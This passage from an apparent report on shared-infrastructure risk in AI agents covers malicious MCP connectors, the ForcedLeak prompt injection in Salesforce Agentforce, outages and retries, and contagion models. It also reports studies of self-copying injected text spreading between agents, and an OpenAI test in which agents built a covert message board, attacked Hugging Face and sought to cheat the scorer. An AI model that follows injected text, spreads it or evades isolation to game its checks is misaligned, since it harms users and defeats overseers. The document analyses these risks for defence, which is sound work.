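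A developer took advantage of this in September 2025 with a connector called postmark-mcp. Postmark, a company that sends emails for other businesses, had a genuine connector of that name on GitHub. ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails* describes how the developer copied the genuine code and published it on npm, the main public store for JavaScript packages. From version 1.0.16, one added line sent a hidden copy of every email to an address the developer controlled. The emails still reached the right people, so users had little reason to suspect anything.

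Postmark confirmed that it had nothing to do with the package and had never published its connector on npm. The package was less well established than Postmark and The Stack made it sound. The developer uploaded it on 15 September and, by The Stack's dating, added the malicious line on 17 September. Postmark wrote that the developer had built trust over 15 versions, but those harmless versions spanned only about two days. The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* reported 1,500 downloads a week, while The Hacker News (2025) gives a total of 1,643. Downloads generally overstate the number of users, and probably a few hundred organisations at most sent real mail through this connector.

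Koi Security, the company that found the malicious line, called the connector the first malicious MCP server seen in real use. Its co-founder told ITPro that such connectors do not appear in companies' software inventories and escape the usual checks on vendors. This makes the clean-up harder, because the developer deleted the package from npm but that did not remove it from anyone's computer. Attackers have since used the method again. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes a package from June 2026 that imitated the official connector for Postgres, a widely used database program. The package sent information about the user's machine to an outsider as soon as it was installed.

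A malicious connector harms only those who install it, but faulty sample code can spread further because developers copy it into their own connectors. In June 2025 the security company Trend Micro reported such a fault in Anthropic's sample connector for SQLite, another database program. The connector put text from outside directly into database commands, so a stranger could change what the commands did. Developers had copied the code more than 5,000 times on GitHub before Anthropic archived it in May 2025, though many of the copies were probably never used. Anthropic considered archived code outside the scope of its security work and did not plan a fix.

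The main dispute of 2026 is about the design of MCP itself. A host can start a server as a program on its own machine and exchange messages with it through the program's standard input and output, a method called stdio. The host's settings contain the command that starts the program, and Anthropic's software kits run the command they receive. This is harmless on a laptop if the owner wrote the settings, because the owner could have run the command anyway. It becomes dangerous when a company runs the host on a public web server and lets outsiders influence the settings, because they may then be able to run commands on the company's machine.

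OX Security, an Israeli company, published an investigation of this behaviour on 15 April 2026. According to SoftwareSeni, OX called the behaviour a design flaw that needed fixing in the protocol. OX cited the "Secure by Design" principles of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, to argue that Anthropic was responsible as the protocol's owner. Anthropic replied that this was "expected behaviour". In the statement quoted by flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a commentary that sides with OX, Anthropic calls it an explicit part of how stdio works. Anthropic holds that a developer who lets outsiders influence the command must make sure it is safe.

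Flyingpenguin answers with the example of Flowise, a tool for building agents. Its developers filtered the commands, but the filter failed. This shows that the job is harder than it sounds, although LiteLLM fixed the problem in its own product. Anthropic has a point that a local connector cannot work unless the host starts some program, but OX has the better argument about defaults. If the kits accepted only approved programs unless a developer chose otherwise, new products would start out safe. Without such a default, thousands of teams have to discover the same danger separately, and some will get the filter wrong.

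The published figures give only a rough idea of the size of the problem. Using Shodan, a search engine for machines on the public internet, OX confirmed 7,374 vulnerable servers, less than 4% of the more than 200,000 it estimated were exposed. Flyingpenguin also cites 73 million downloads of Anthropic's Python kit and more than 32,000 code repositories that depend on it. These figures indicate how widely developers have adopted the design, but a program built with the kit is vulnerable to this attack only if an outsider can influence the command.

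### Agents that obey a stranger's text

The Drift attackers stole tokens, and users of postmark-mcp unknowingly gave a stranger's program access to their mail. Prompt injection requires neither, because an agent that already has permission does the work for the attacker.

Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives its operator's rules, the user's request and any retrieved data as text, and has no reliable way to tell which parts are commands. If an email contains a sentence that looks like an instruction, the model may follow it. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker leaves instructions where an agent will read them later, such as in an email or a database record.

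The security company Noma found a serious vulnerability in Agentforce, Salesforce's hosted agent platform. Many companies use a Salesforce feature called Web-to-Lead, which turns enquiries submitted through a public website into records for sales staff. A visitor could write instructions into the enquiry form, and they took effect when an employee asked the agent to handle the enquiry. The agent would then treat the visitor's text as part of its task, look up other customer records and produce output that sent them to an outside web address.

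Salesforce restricted the web addresses that its Agentforce agent's output could reach. However, SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* explains that the attack used a domain that Salesforce still trusted after its registration had lapsed, so whoever registered it next could receive the data. Paganini (2025), in *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection*, lists two other weaknesses that the attack relied on: poor checks on the text that reached the agent and a model that followed instructions too readily.

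The flaw affected any organisation that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead switched on, according to The Hacker News (2025). These customers were at risk even if they made no mistakes. They had separate databases, staff and websites, and shared only the platform's design. An attacker would have needed to submit a form to each company and wait for an employee to process it, so the thefts would have been more spread out than in the Drift breach. But the same text could have worked at one company after another.

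Researchers rather than attackers found this flaw, so its reach measures exposure rather than harm. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports that Noma rated it 9.1 on the industry's ten-point severity scale and later raised the score to 9.4. Noma has a commercial interest in such findings because it sells security for AI agents, and it had recently raised $100 million. But Salesforce took the problem seriously enough to change its platform. Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce had released patches by the time Noma made it public on 25 September. A Salesforce spokesperson told Salesforce Ben, a news site for the company's users, that the patches prevent agents from sending output to untrusted addresses.

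That repair blocks the route by which data leaves, whether or not the model recognises a malicious instruction. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, argues for this approach. He uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has access to private data, reads text from strangers and can send information out. He recommends removing one of the three, usually the last, because a filter that stops 99% of attacks is not good enough against someone who can keep trying. On a shared platform, an attacker could submit one form to each of 500 companies. If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting past the filter, five will succeed on average. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%.

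Restricting what an agent can send is harder when its job is to send things. The furniture maker's invoice agent reads emails from strangers and sends payment orders, and it might also write to suppliers whose own agents read the messages. Blocking unknown web addresses would not stop it from paying a fraudster through the bank. The company could let the agent prepare payments but require the clerk to approve any new bank details. This would reduce the time the agent saves, and it would work only if the clerk checked the details with the supplier before approving them.

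## Outages and faulty updates, and when a shared gateway prevents them

Drift's customers' systems ran normally while attackers were copying tokens from Drift. An outage stops agents even if nobody steals anything. This can happen even when the agents' models are working, because an agent also needs a gateway to accept its requests, a credential store to issue its tokens and a machine to run its program.

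### How agents stop while their models still work

The best-documented gateway outages of 2026 happened at OpenRouter, a hosted gateway. OpenRouter has to check a customer's key before it passes on each request. It normally checks keys against a cache, a fast temporary copy of database entries, which depends on an outside supplier (OpenRouter, 2026). On 17 February the cache lost its connections to the database, and about 20% of requests failed. After 13 minutes the cache began to recover, but its entries were no longer valid, so every request needed a fresh database lookup. The database could not keep up, and 80–90% of requests failed for the next 25 minutes. A similar outage two days later lasted 35 minutes. OpenRouter reports no fault at any model provider.

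Many customers received the error "User not found", which normally means a key is wrong, and some spent the outage checking their own settings. An agent program could make a similar mistake, because developers often write programs that wait and retry when a service is busy but give up when a key is invalid. OpenRouter's engineers also misread the problem at first. A flood of hostile traffic had arrived during the first failure, so they strengthened their defences against it, and the real fault was still there two days later.

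Losing an identity service, which checks who is making a request, has a similar effect. On 25 July 2026, a configuration update at OpenAI stopped an internal service from retrieving user data. According to OpenAI, logins and other requests then failed for some users of ChatGPT, its programming interface and its coding agent, Codex. Engineers reversed the update after about 50 minutes. Because of a separate bug, an automated system later reapplied the update, causing a second disruption of about half an hour.

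If the identity service that issues tokens fails, agents that already hold a valid token can keep working until it expires. If tokens last an hour and agents renew them at evenly spread times, half the agents lose access within 30 minutes of the failure and all of them within the hour. Short-lived tokens limit what a thief can do, but they leave less time to repair the service before agents lose access.

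Customers of a hosted agent platform have the fewest options during an outage. A company that runs its own agent program can bypass a failed gateway by connecting directly to a model provider, if it already has an account there. On a hosted platform, the vendor also holds the program, its connections and the record of unfinished tasks, so the customer can either do the work by hand or wait.

### Two cloud outages in autumn 2025

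Gateways and agent platforms usually run in rented data centres and behind other companies' networks, so an outage can begin several suppliers away from the agent. On 19 October 2025, Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), lost access to DynamoDB, a widely used database service, in its Northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to DNS, the directory programs use to look up a service's internet address.

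One AWS program writes plans for DynamoDB's directory entries, and three copies of a second program apply them independently, so that updates continue if one copy fails. That night, this redundancy contributed to the outage because two of the copies interfered with each other. One copy was unusually slow. It had checked that its plan was the latest, but by the time it applied the plan, another copy had applied a much newer one. The slow copy overwrote the newer plan with its old one. The other copy's clean-up routine then deleted the old plan as outdated, which left the directory entry empty and blocked further updates.

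Engineers restored the directory in a little over two and a half hours, though the whole disruption lasted about fourteen and a half hours. Virtual machines that were already running stayed up, but customers could not start new ones for much of the night and morning. The service that issues temporary AWS tokens had two periods of errors, each lasting nearly an hour and a half. People phoning companies that used AWS's call-centre product heard busy tones or silence, so some of the harm reached people who were not AWS customers.

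Using another region did not always help. For about an hour and a half, customers of Redshift, an AWS data service, could not run queries in any region with one common type of login, because Redshift relied on an identity service in Northern Virginia. AWS's support site switched to another region as planned, but faulty account data then locked out legitimate users.

On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare had its worst outage since 2019 (Cloudflare, 2025). A change to database permissions caused a query to return duplicate rows, which doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare uses to recognise automated visitors. The software that handles traffic to customers' websites accepted at most 200 entries, so it failed when it read the longer file. Cloudflare rebuilt the file every five minutes, and at first only some versions were faulty, so the network kept recovering and failing again. This led the engineers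 to suspect an attack. The trouble began at 11:20 UTC, most traffic was flowing by 14:30, and all systems were normal at 17:06. Many users could not log in to applications protected by Cloudflare, but those who had already logged in were unaffected.

Neither AWS's nor Cloudflare's account names the outside AI services that its outage disrupted. Converge Digest lists SageMaker, AWS's service for building and running AI models, among more than 75 affected AWS services. The chief executive of Perplexity, an AI search company, publicly blamed AWS for his company's outage that day. In November, news reports listed ChatGPT and Claude among the services that Cloudflare's failure disrupted. These reports show that each outage disrupted more than one AI product, but there appears to be no public count of the agents that stopped or the work they left unfinished.

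### Retries and sudden switching

A program that gets no response usually tries again. This is sensible after a brief fault, but when a service is overloaded, each retry adds to the load. Retries can also multiply along a chain. If an agent framework, a gateway and the provider's own software each make up to three attempts, one request can become 27 attempts at the last service. An agent can add more, because the program reports a failed tool call to the model as text, and the model may call the same tool again. Unlike a clerk, who gives up after a few error pages, an agent left running overnight can continue until it reaches a limit set by its developers.

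A similar problem delayed recovery at AWS. After the database returned, the system that manages AWS's servers had to renew contact with all of them at once. There were so many servers that renewals expired before the system could finish them, and each expired renewal went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Its engineers reduced the incoming work and restarted parts of the system, and took about three hours to restore contact with all the servers. At Cloudflare, a backlog of logins and retries made the customer control panel unreliable for about 50 minutes after the main repair.

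Extra load can also come from a provider's own systems. On 2 June 2026 an internal service at OpenAI kept opening connections to a shared component until it had used up capacity that other services needed. Codex then rejected valid requests with an error that normally means the user has sent too many. Defences against overload can also cause failures. An outage on 23 July began with an infrastructure provider's network maintenance. OpenAI reports that the provider's automatic protection against hostile traffic then caused a second round of failures. The two rounds together lasted almost seven hours.

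Switching to another provider also moves the load, which can overload that provider. Suppose two equal providers each run at 70% of capacity. If one fails and all its customers switch, the other faces demand equal to 140% of its capacity. With *n* equal providers, the remaining ones can absorb the loss of one only if each normally uses no more than (*n* − 1)/*n* of its capacity, which is 50% for two providers and 75% for four. A shared gateway makes overload more likely because it can redirect thousands of customers within seconds, before the second provider can add machines. There may also be few other providers to send them to. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that over 80% of deployments depend on just three model providers.

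Operators can reduce the danger by spacing out retries and limiting how much traffic they move at once. After its February outages, OpenRouter added a "circuit breaker", which detects a failing cache and refills it gradually, so that requests don't all reach the database at the same time.

### Work that an outage leaves half finished

In the invoice run, the bank carries out a payment and the payment connector returns a confirmation. The agent program sends this through the gateway to the model, which calls the accounting connector to record the payment. If the gateway fails after the bank pays but before the payment is recorded, the hinge maker has its money but the furniture maker's books still show the invoice as unpaid. When service returns, an agent that restarts from the books may pay the invoice again.

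Programmers normally prevent this by attaching a unique reference, known as an idempotency key, to each order. If the bank supports such keys, it ignores a second order with the same reference. An ordinary program that restarts usually repeats the same steps with the same data, but a model may arrange the second run differently, for instance by combining two invoices in one payment, which the bank will then treat as a new order. Having the program create the reference from the invoice number is safer than letting the model choose one, but it doesn't settle how to handle a combined payment.

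A missing reply is ambiguous too, because the order may never have reached the bank, or the bank may have carried it out and the confirmation got lost. So even after the gateway is repaired, a customer's agent shouldn't resume until someone has compared the bank's records with the books and checked for emails the agent has already sent to suppliers.

A partial failure can leave more of this work than a complete one. Suppose 10,000 companies each pay 20 invoices over an eight-hour day, and their agents record each payment five seconds after making it. A gateway that stops completely leaves about 35 payments unrecorded. If it instead fails one request in five for 13 minutes, as OpenRouter did in February, and payments continue at the usual rate, about 5,400 go out. If each needs one more model request before the agent records it, and no retry succeeds, over 1,000 are left unrecorded. The real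 number would be lower, because some runs would fail before making a payment, but the example suggests that operators should sometimes shut down a failing gateway completely.

### The CrowdStrike update as a measure

The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 is the usual point of comparison for a faulty update. The update was a data file that made the company's security software read memory it should not have. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but machines that had already crashed often couldn't stay on long enough to receive the correction. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows devices. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed treatment, because the affected devices were in organisations that many people rely on.

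Parametrix, which insures companies against cloud outages, estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft. It expected insurance to cover 10% to 20% of that. CyberCube, which models cyber losses for insurers, estimated insured losses worldwide at $400 million to $1.5 billion. Both firms' estimates are rough, because they made them within about a week from models rather than settled claims. Delta Air Lines later put its own loss at about $500 million.

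Cloudflare's outage had a related cause, a data file that the receiving software could not handle. But Cloudflare controlled the machines and could replace the file without customers' help, so most traffic was moving again in just over three hours. A faulty update to a hosted gateway would probably be more like this outage. The CrowdStrike outage is a better comparison for agents that run on employees' computers and update themselves, if a faulty update stops those computers from starting.

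### What switching does for reliability

If a company uses only one model provider, its AI agents stop working when that provider has an outage. Many companies have a gateway mainly so that they can switch to another provider when this happens. This is a good reason to have one, as an example with independent failures shows.

A company that relies on one provider with 99.5% availability is down 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. That availability is realistic. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* gives company-reported figures over 90 days of 99.64% for ChatGPT and 99.4% for Claude's website. If the company adds a gateway with 99.9% availability and a second provider as reliable as the first, it can work when the gateway and at least one provider are up. The probability of this is 0.999 × (1 − 0.005²), or about 0.9990, so the company is down about 0.10% of the time, or 9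 hours a year.

Next, suppose four groups of companies each use a different provider and no gateway. All four groups are down together only when all four providers fail at once, which has a probability of 0.005⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. If all four groups use the same gateway, they are all down whenever the gateway is down.

| Arrangement | One company is down | All four groups are down together |
|---|---|---|
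| A different provider for each group, no gateway | 0.5% (44 hours a year) | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ (0.02 seconds a year) |
| One shared gateway and two providers | 0.10% (9 hours a year) | 0.10% (9 hours a year) |
| A separate gateway for each group, the same two providers | 0.10% (9 hours a year) | 0.0025% (13 minutes a year) |

Each company becomes about five times as reliable with the shared gateway, while simultaneous failure becomes over a million times as likely. A company that looks only at its own downtime should choose the gateway. Total downtime across all the companies also falls by about four-fifths, so the shared arrangement is worse overall only if simultaneous outages do much more harm than separate ones. They might if, for instance, every company needs temporary staff on the same afternoon or the outage continues past a payment deadline.

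The last row shows that companies can get the same benefit from gateways they run themselves, provided those gateways fail independently. The gateways might still share code and receive the same faulty version, which would raise the true figure for simultaneous failure.

Annual totals also don't show how long each outage lasts. Nine hours of downtime a year could be fourteen 38-minute outages like the one at OpenRouter on 17 February, or one outage that lasts a whole working day. Few companies would miss a payment deadline because of a 38-minute outage, but many might if the gateway were down all day.

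In this example, the gateway improves reliability only if its own availability is above 1/1.005, or about 99.5%. A company that never sets up a second provider ends up slightly worse off, with downtime of about 0.6%, because it has added something else that can fail. OpenRouter's record gives some support to the 99.9% figure. A staff member who signed as Chris acknowledged a database failure in August 2025 that took the service down for about 45 minutes. With the two February outages, that makes just under two hours in about six months, or roughly 0.05% of the time. There may have been other outages that got less attention. OpenRouter conceded that an outage of its own "undercuts that promise" of protection from provider failures.

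### When switching fails

Overlapping outages on 3 September 2026 cast doubt on the assumption that providers fail independently. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* dates Anthropic's errors from about 13:23 UTC and those of Grok, SpaceXAI's chatbot, from 13:30. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that a routing error kept some users out of ChatGPT and Codex from about 14:43 to 15:17, while the other two services were still having problems. If three providers each failed independently 0.5% of the time, all three would be down together for about 4 seconds a year. At that rate, 34 minutes of joint downtime would take more than 500 years to accumulate, although many requests still got through during these outages.

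A shared data centre may explain part of this. SpaceXAI blamed Grok's trouble on an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to its "compute partners". ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* notes that Anthropic had agreed in May to rent all the capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre there. Anthropic said only that the cause was an infrastructure issue, and nobody has confirmed a connection. If Claude and Grok did fail for the same reason, only the overlap with OpenAI's outage was a coincidence. Two independent providers would be down together for about 13 minutes a year, so an overlap of 34 minutes would be unremarkable. Some users suspected that people leaving Claude and Grok had overloaded ChatGPT, but OpenAI's explanation, a routing error, does not support this.

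The overlapping outages that day undermined companies' plans to switch models if one failed. Ticong (2026) observes in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* that switching does little good when several services fail at once. According to IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*, Cursor, a coding tool that uses models from several providers, blamed its own problems on the failures at Claude and Grok.

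Switching can also fail when the second provider is working. Developers often spend many weeks rewording a prompt until one model stops making mistakes, and another model may respond differently to the same words. A gateway can translate the list of tools into the second provider's format, but the new model may still leave out a field or call the tools in a different order. In the invoice run, the model might record a payment before the bank has confirmed it.

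Stored data is harder to move. Some providers keep conversations, uploaded files or search indexes on their own machines, and the agent sends only a reference that other providers cannot use. OpenAI's outage of 23 July affected file search and downloads as well as model requests. If the furniture maker had kept its supplier contracts only with OpenAI, switching to another provider's model would not have let the agent read them.

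Switching to another supplier of the same model is easier. In the forum thread where OpenRouter's Chris apologised, another participant noted that Google and Amazon, as well as Anthropic, run Claude. Such a switch avoids most of the trouble with prompts and tools, but not with files held by the original supplier, and it doesn't help if the suppliers share the equipment that failed.

A poor substitute may go unnoticed because it still returns answers. In March 2026, a supplier to AurInfer Labs, a small gateway, failed, and the gateway redirected requests for one family of models to an alternative, according to a status notice copied by Pingoru (2026). An uptime monitor would count the substitute's replies as successes whether or not they were good. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, calls this silent degradation and warns that a service can be "continuously available and continuously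 wrong". Shelby also regards dependence on one provider with no rehearsed alternative as a serious weakness, even if the AI system is otherwise trustworthy. The furniture maker could rehearse by giving the second model a batch of old invoices, with the payment connector switched off, and comparing the payment orders it prepares with the payments the company made.

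## Failures that spread between agents, and agents that act at the same moment

Most victims of the LiteLLM releases, the Drift thefts and the OpenRouter outages had no dealings with each other. In each case, they were harmed together because they used the same component. Contagion, by contrast, requires a connection between victims. For example, a hijacked agent at the furniture maker could email malicious instructions to the hinge maker's agent, which might pass them on to the steel supplier's agent.

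### When a failure dies out and when it spreads

In the standard model of contagion, agents are linked at random and a failure has the same chance of passing along every link. Suppose each agent has four links. An agent that catches the failure through one link can pass it on through the other three. If the chance of passing is 20%, the agent infects 0.6 others on average, so each round is smaller than the last and the failure dies out. If the chance is 50%, the average is 1.5 and the failure can reach much of the network. The threshold is the chance at which the average is one, which here is a third.

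When some agents have more links than others, the threshold is

E[k] / (E[k²] − E[k])

where k is an agent's number of links and E[ ] means the average over all agents. The square appears because links count twice: an agent with many links is more likely to catch the failure, and it then passes the failure to more agents.

In a network of 100,000 agents with four links each, the formula gives a threshold of 4 / (16 − 4), or 33%. If 100 of those agents have 500 links instead, the average number of links rises only from 4 to about 4.5, but the average of the squares rises from 16 to about 266, and the threshold falls to about 1.7%. Only one agent in a thousand is a hub, but about one link in nine leads to a hub, so a spreading failure soon reaches one. A large retailer's purchasing agent that writes to hundreds of suppliers would be such a hub.

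The threshold determines whether a failure can spread widely, but not how far it gets. At a 5% chance of passing, an outbreak that takes hold in the network with hubs reaches only about 2,500 of the 100,000 agents, but it reaches about 95 of the 100 hubs, which may well be the agents with the most authority. Protecting the hubs is also a good way to stop an outbreak. If the 100 hubs can neither catch the failure nor pass it on, the threshold rises to about 37%, whereas protecting 100 ordinary agents would change almost nothing.

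The model leaves out several factors that affect how far a failure spreads. Real agents probably exchange most of their messages within one company, so a failure may keep returning to the same few agents instead of reaching new ones. Agents that run on the same AI model tend to share its weaknesses, so a text may fool nearly all of them or hardly any. People can also disconnect agents once they notice a problem. But a link can carry many messages, and each gives the failure another chance to spread.

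*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) also concludes that a threshold governs contagion between agents and that dividing the network into segments changes that threshold, though the paper's numbers are only illustrative. There appear to be no public data on how many links companies' agents have with each other, so nobody can say which side of the threshold they are on.

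### Experiments with text that spreads

Researchers have measured how often malicious text passes between agents, mostly in small test networks. They use prompt injection with an added instruction to copy the text to other agents. Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, compared text that copied itself with text that did not. The self-copying text did better in most attacks. Its success rate was about 14% higher with GPT-4o, and it was about three times as effective with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Data theft was an exception because the extra work of copying the text made the attack less reliable as the number of agents grew.

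Self-copying text succeeded about 20% less often when agents saw only some of the messages than when they all shared one message history, because a single agent that ignored the text could stop it from spreading further. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) adds that the infection followed logistic growth in decentralised networks, spreading slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again when few uninfected agents remained.

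*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a review of the dangers that arise when AI systems interact, describes a much larger experiment from the same period. Gu and colleagues used one manipulated image to spread harmful instructions through a network of up to a million agents. The number of steps needed grew only logarithmically with the number of agents. If infections double at every step, for example, a million agents take 20 steps and two million take 21. A larger network would therefore give people hardly any more time to react.

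Errors can build up along a chain of agents without an attacker. In a small experiment for the same review, GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles. The share of factual questions it could answer correctly from the text fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Newer models would probably do better, but an order that passes through several agents could still lose its delivery date.

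Two studies from 2026 used more realistic agents and reached rather different conclusions. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked OpenClaw, a free agent program that people run on their own machines and that had more than 40,000 active copies. They ran the unmodified program on an isolated network and tried three routes of infection and three harmful payloads on five models. The attacks succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials. The infection passed through up to five agents in a row without further help from the researchers, and it weakened mainly because models reworded the text as they copied it.

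The most successful route was a malicious add-on from OpenClaw's public marketplace, which had an 82% success rate and worked on all five models. Contagion and a shared component reinforced each other, because infected agents recommended the add-on and the marketplace gave each new victim an exact copy, so rewording did not weaken the attack as it spread.

If each agent had four links and a 63% chance of passing the infection along each, it would infect about 1.9 others, well above the threshold. But 63% is the success rate of attacks that the researchers set up, and a link between two real companies may never carry such a message. OpenClaw's optional sandbox, which cuts the agent off from the rest of the machine, stopped the attack completely. Zhang and colleagues examined public configurations and found that none enabled the controls that would break the cycle. People who publish their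 settings may not be typical, but the finding suggests that many users keep the program's default protection.

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tried to spread beliefs between AI agents. In one of their two settings, six agents worked on a shared coding project for 30 turns each. One agent started with a system prompt (standing instructions given before any task) to hold a belief and win over the others. Another model had improved these prompts over many rounds by keeping the versions that spread beliefs best. The researchers counted an agent as infected only if its own memory file contained text clearly arguing for the belief at the end.

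Harmless beliefs, such as a devotion to whales, spread more easily than harmful ones. Agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and a Qwen model adopted the belief that AI should dominate humans, but those running on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did not. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, but they also report that Haiku adopted the harmless beliefs. When the infected agent could write to only one other agent, that agent usually failed to convince the rest. A brief warning in the system prompt made agents almost immune. The researchers consider the risk real but limited for now.

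The results may differ because the agents were asked to do different things. Zhang and colleagues disguised their text as routine set-up work, whereas another agent suddenly promoting AI supremacy is easier to recognise as odd. A popular agent framework could protect all its users by including the warning or switching on the sandbox by default. However, an attacker who found wording that got past the standard warning could try it on all of those users.

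### The test agents at OpenAI

The largest known case of agents influencing each other happened inside OpenAI in July 2026, during a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents that the company meant to keep isolated from each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how some of them found a way to communicate through a shared internal store of software packages. METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and its team for this investigation included a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group.

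About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this unsanctioned message board between 8 and 13 July. Over 50 had joined within a few hours of the first message. About 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had received a task that an error had made impossible.

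This was partly contagion and partly a common shock. The messages drew agents into projects they hadn't started, but many of the agents already had the same problem and the same reason to cooperate. We therefore can't use the raw number of agents to estimate how easily a plan would spread between agents with different jobs.

The case also does not show that agents at separate companies would behave this way. One developer launched all the agents, set them similar tasks and connected them to the same package store. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the models had reduced safeguards and that an unreleased research model was the main driver. The furniture maker's agent and the hinge maker's agent share neither an internal package store nor a test score to improve.

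The case raises a problem for calculating a contagion threshold. In OpenAI's plan of the test, the agents had no links to each other, but they created some through a shared component that was not designed to carry messages or to hide one user's activity from another. A company that lists which of its agents may write to each other could miss such links.

METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts. METR warns that the data are missing a small part of the activity and that it had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis. OpenAI could remove confidential details, but METR writes that nothing important to its conclusions was lost, except where noted.

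### Do similar models make agents sell together?

Agents can also cause harm together without exchanging messages, if they all react to the same event at the same time. The usual example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later research concluded that high-speed trading programs contributed to the crash but did not cause it.

Like Reed and colleagues, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* predicts that agents built on a few similar models will behave alike. The review warns that synchronised trading could become much worse if a handful of models made the decisions behind seemingly different traders. It gives good reasons to think that agents on the same model form similar views, but it does not test the argument's other claim, that similar views lead to simultaneous selling.

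Gong (2026), in *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, turns the same concern into a formal model. It describes each trading agent by five quantities:

- how far it can act without human approval
- how much its model and data differ from those of other agents
- how closely its trades follow the same signals, at the same speed, as other agents' trades
- how much it depends on suppliers that other agents also use
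- how well people can monitor and stop it

In Gong's model, agents' trades become more alike when the agents respond to common signals or depend on common suppliers, and less alike when their models and data differ. The suppliers include cloud companies, model providers, data vendors and middleware, so this is one of the few financial models that include the orchestration layer. Gong proposes that systemic risk accelerates if autonomy and dependence on shared suppliers grow faster than supervision.

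Gong specifies the direction of each effect but not its size, so the model cannot show whether one matters much more than the rest. Gong describes the work as conceptual and uncalibrated. The paper's exploratory data study is about a different question, how share prices react to news about AI capabilities.

### Kohli's simulation of AI wealth management

*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates agents that invest for private clients. Each agent forms a view of the market, chooses a mix of shares and cash, runs an automatic risk check and trades. The market consists of 20 large US companies, and its price movements are drawn from their actual daily returns between 1990 and 2022. The agents' trades also move prices. This effect grows with the square root of the trades that the market has not yet absorbed, so four times as much selling lowers the price twice as far.

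Kohli set the other quantities from published data where possible. One model provider serves 80.5% of clients, the leading chatbot's share of worldwide use in September 2026. Models from different providers share 48% of the variation in their views, an estimate from Ross and colleagues' experiment with trading agents. Another 40% of the variation in each agent's view comes from the client's personal circumstances. The agents trade about as actively as American households. In the main version, they manage 5% of the stock market.

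Many agents also follow automatic rules that protect clients from losses. Half reduce their shareholdings when prices swing more than a set amount, and 30% sell half their shares when a portfolio falls more than 15% below its peak. Clients are more likely to consult their agents after a big market move, which leads to more simultaneous trades.

With these settings, the agents' views vary as much in total as those of about 2.0 independent investors, however many clients there are. With many clients, this effective number is one divided by the average correlation between two agents' views, which is about 0.49 here. Replacing the dominant provider with many small ones would raise the effective number only to about 3.5, because models from different providers still often agree.

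Kohli found that the concentration of model providers hardly changes the severity of crashes, although the argument in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* implies that crashes should be worse when a market of millions has only two effective decision-makers. Kohli measured severity as the fall in the market that the agents' own trades cause in the worst 1% of five-day periods. When agents have a 5% share of the market, that fall is at least 1.41%. If anything, it is slightly smaller when a single provider serves everyone.

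An agent's view is mostly about which shares to prefer, so it buys one company's shares and sells another's. A million agents with the same view can therefore badly distort the prices of individual companies while the market as a whole barely moves. A market-wide fall requires agents to move from shares into cash together. The automatic risk rules make agents do this because the rules all respond to the same price swings. Agents with identical views cause much less damage if they review each client only once a month, on different days. With always-on agents, the worst market falls are 1.47 to 1.90 times as large.

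Falling prices can also trigger risk rules that cause more selling, which lowers prices further. If each 1% fall triggers sales that lower prices by another 0.5%, an initial 1% fall grows to 1 / (1 − 0.5), or 2%. If each 1% fall triggers a further 0.95%, the total is 20%, and at 1% the total has no limit. Kohli found no point at which falls became unlimited in the main version. Tripling the agents' share of the market from 5% to 15% raises the worst falls only from 1.41% to 2.16%.

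That reassuring result depends on the square-root rule, under which each extra sale does less damage than the one before. Kohli also tested markets where other investors withdraw when prices become volatile. In the most severe version, one of three simulated markets collapsed.

Concentration among providers does matter when one provider fails. Kohli gave one provider's agents false bad news for five days. The market fell by 1.05% when that provider served 80% of agents, but by only 0.19% when it served 10%. When every provider's agents received the false news, the market fell by about 1.2% or 1.3%, however many providers there were. A faulty market-data connector used by agents on all models would be a failure of this second type, so a company could not protect itself by choosing an unusual model.

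### Which remedies worked in the simulation

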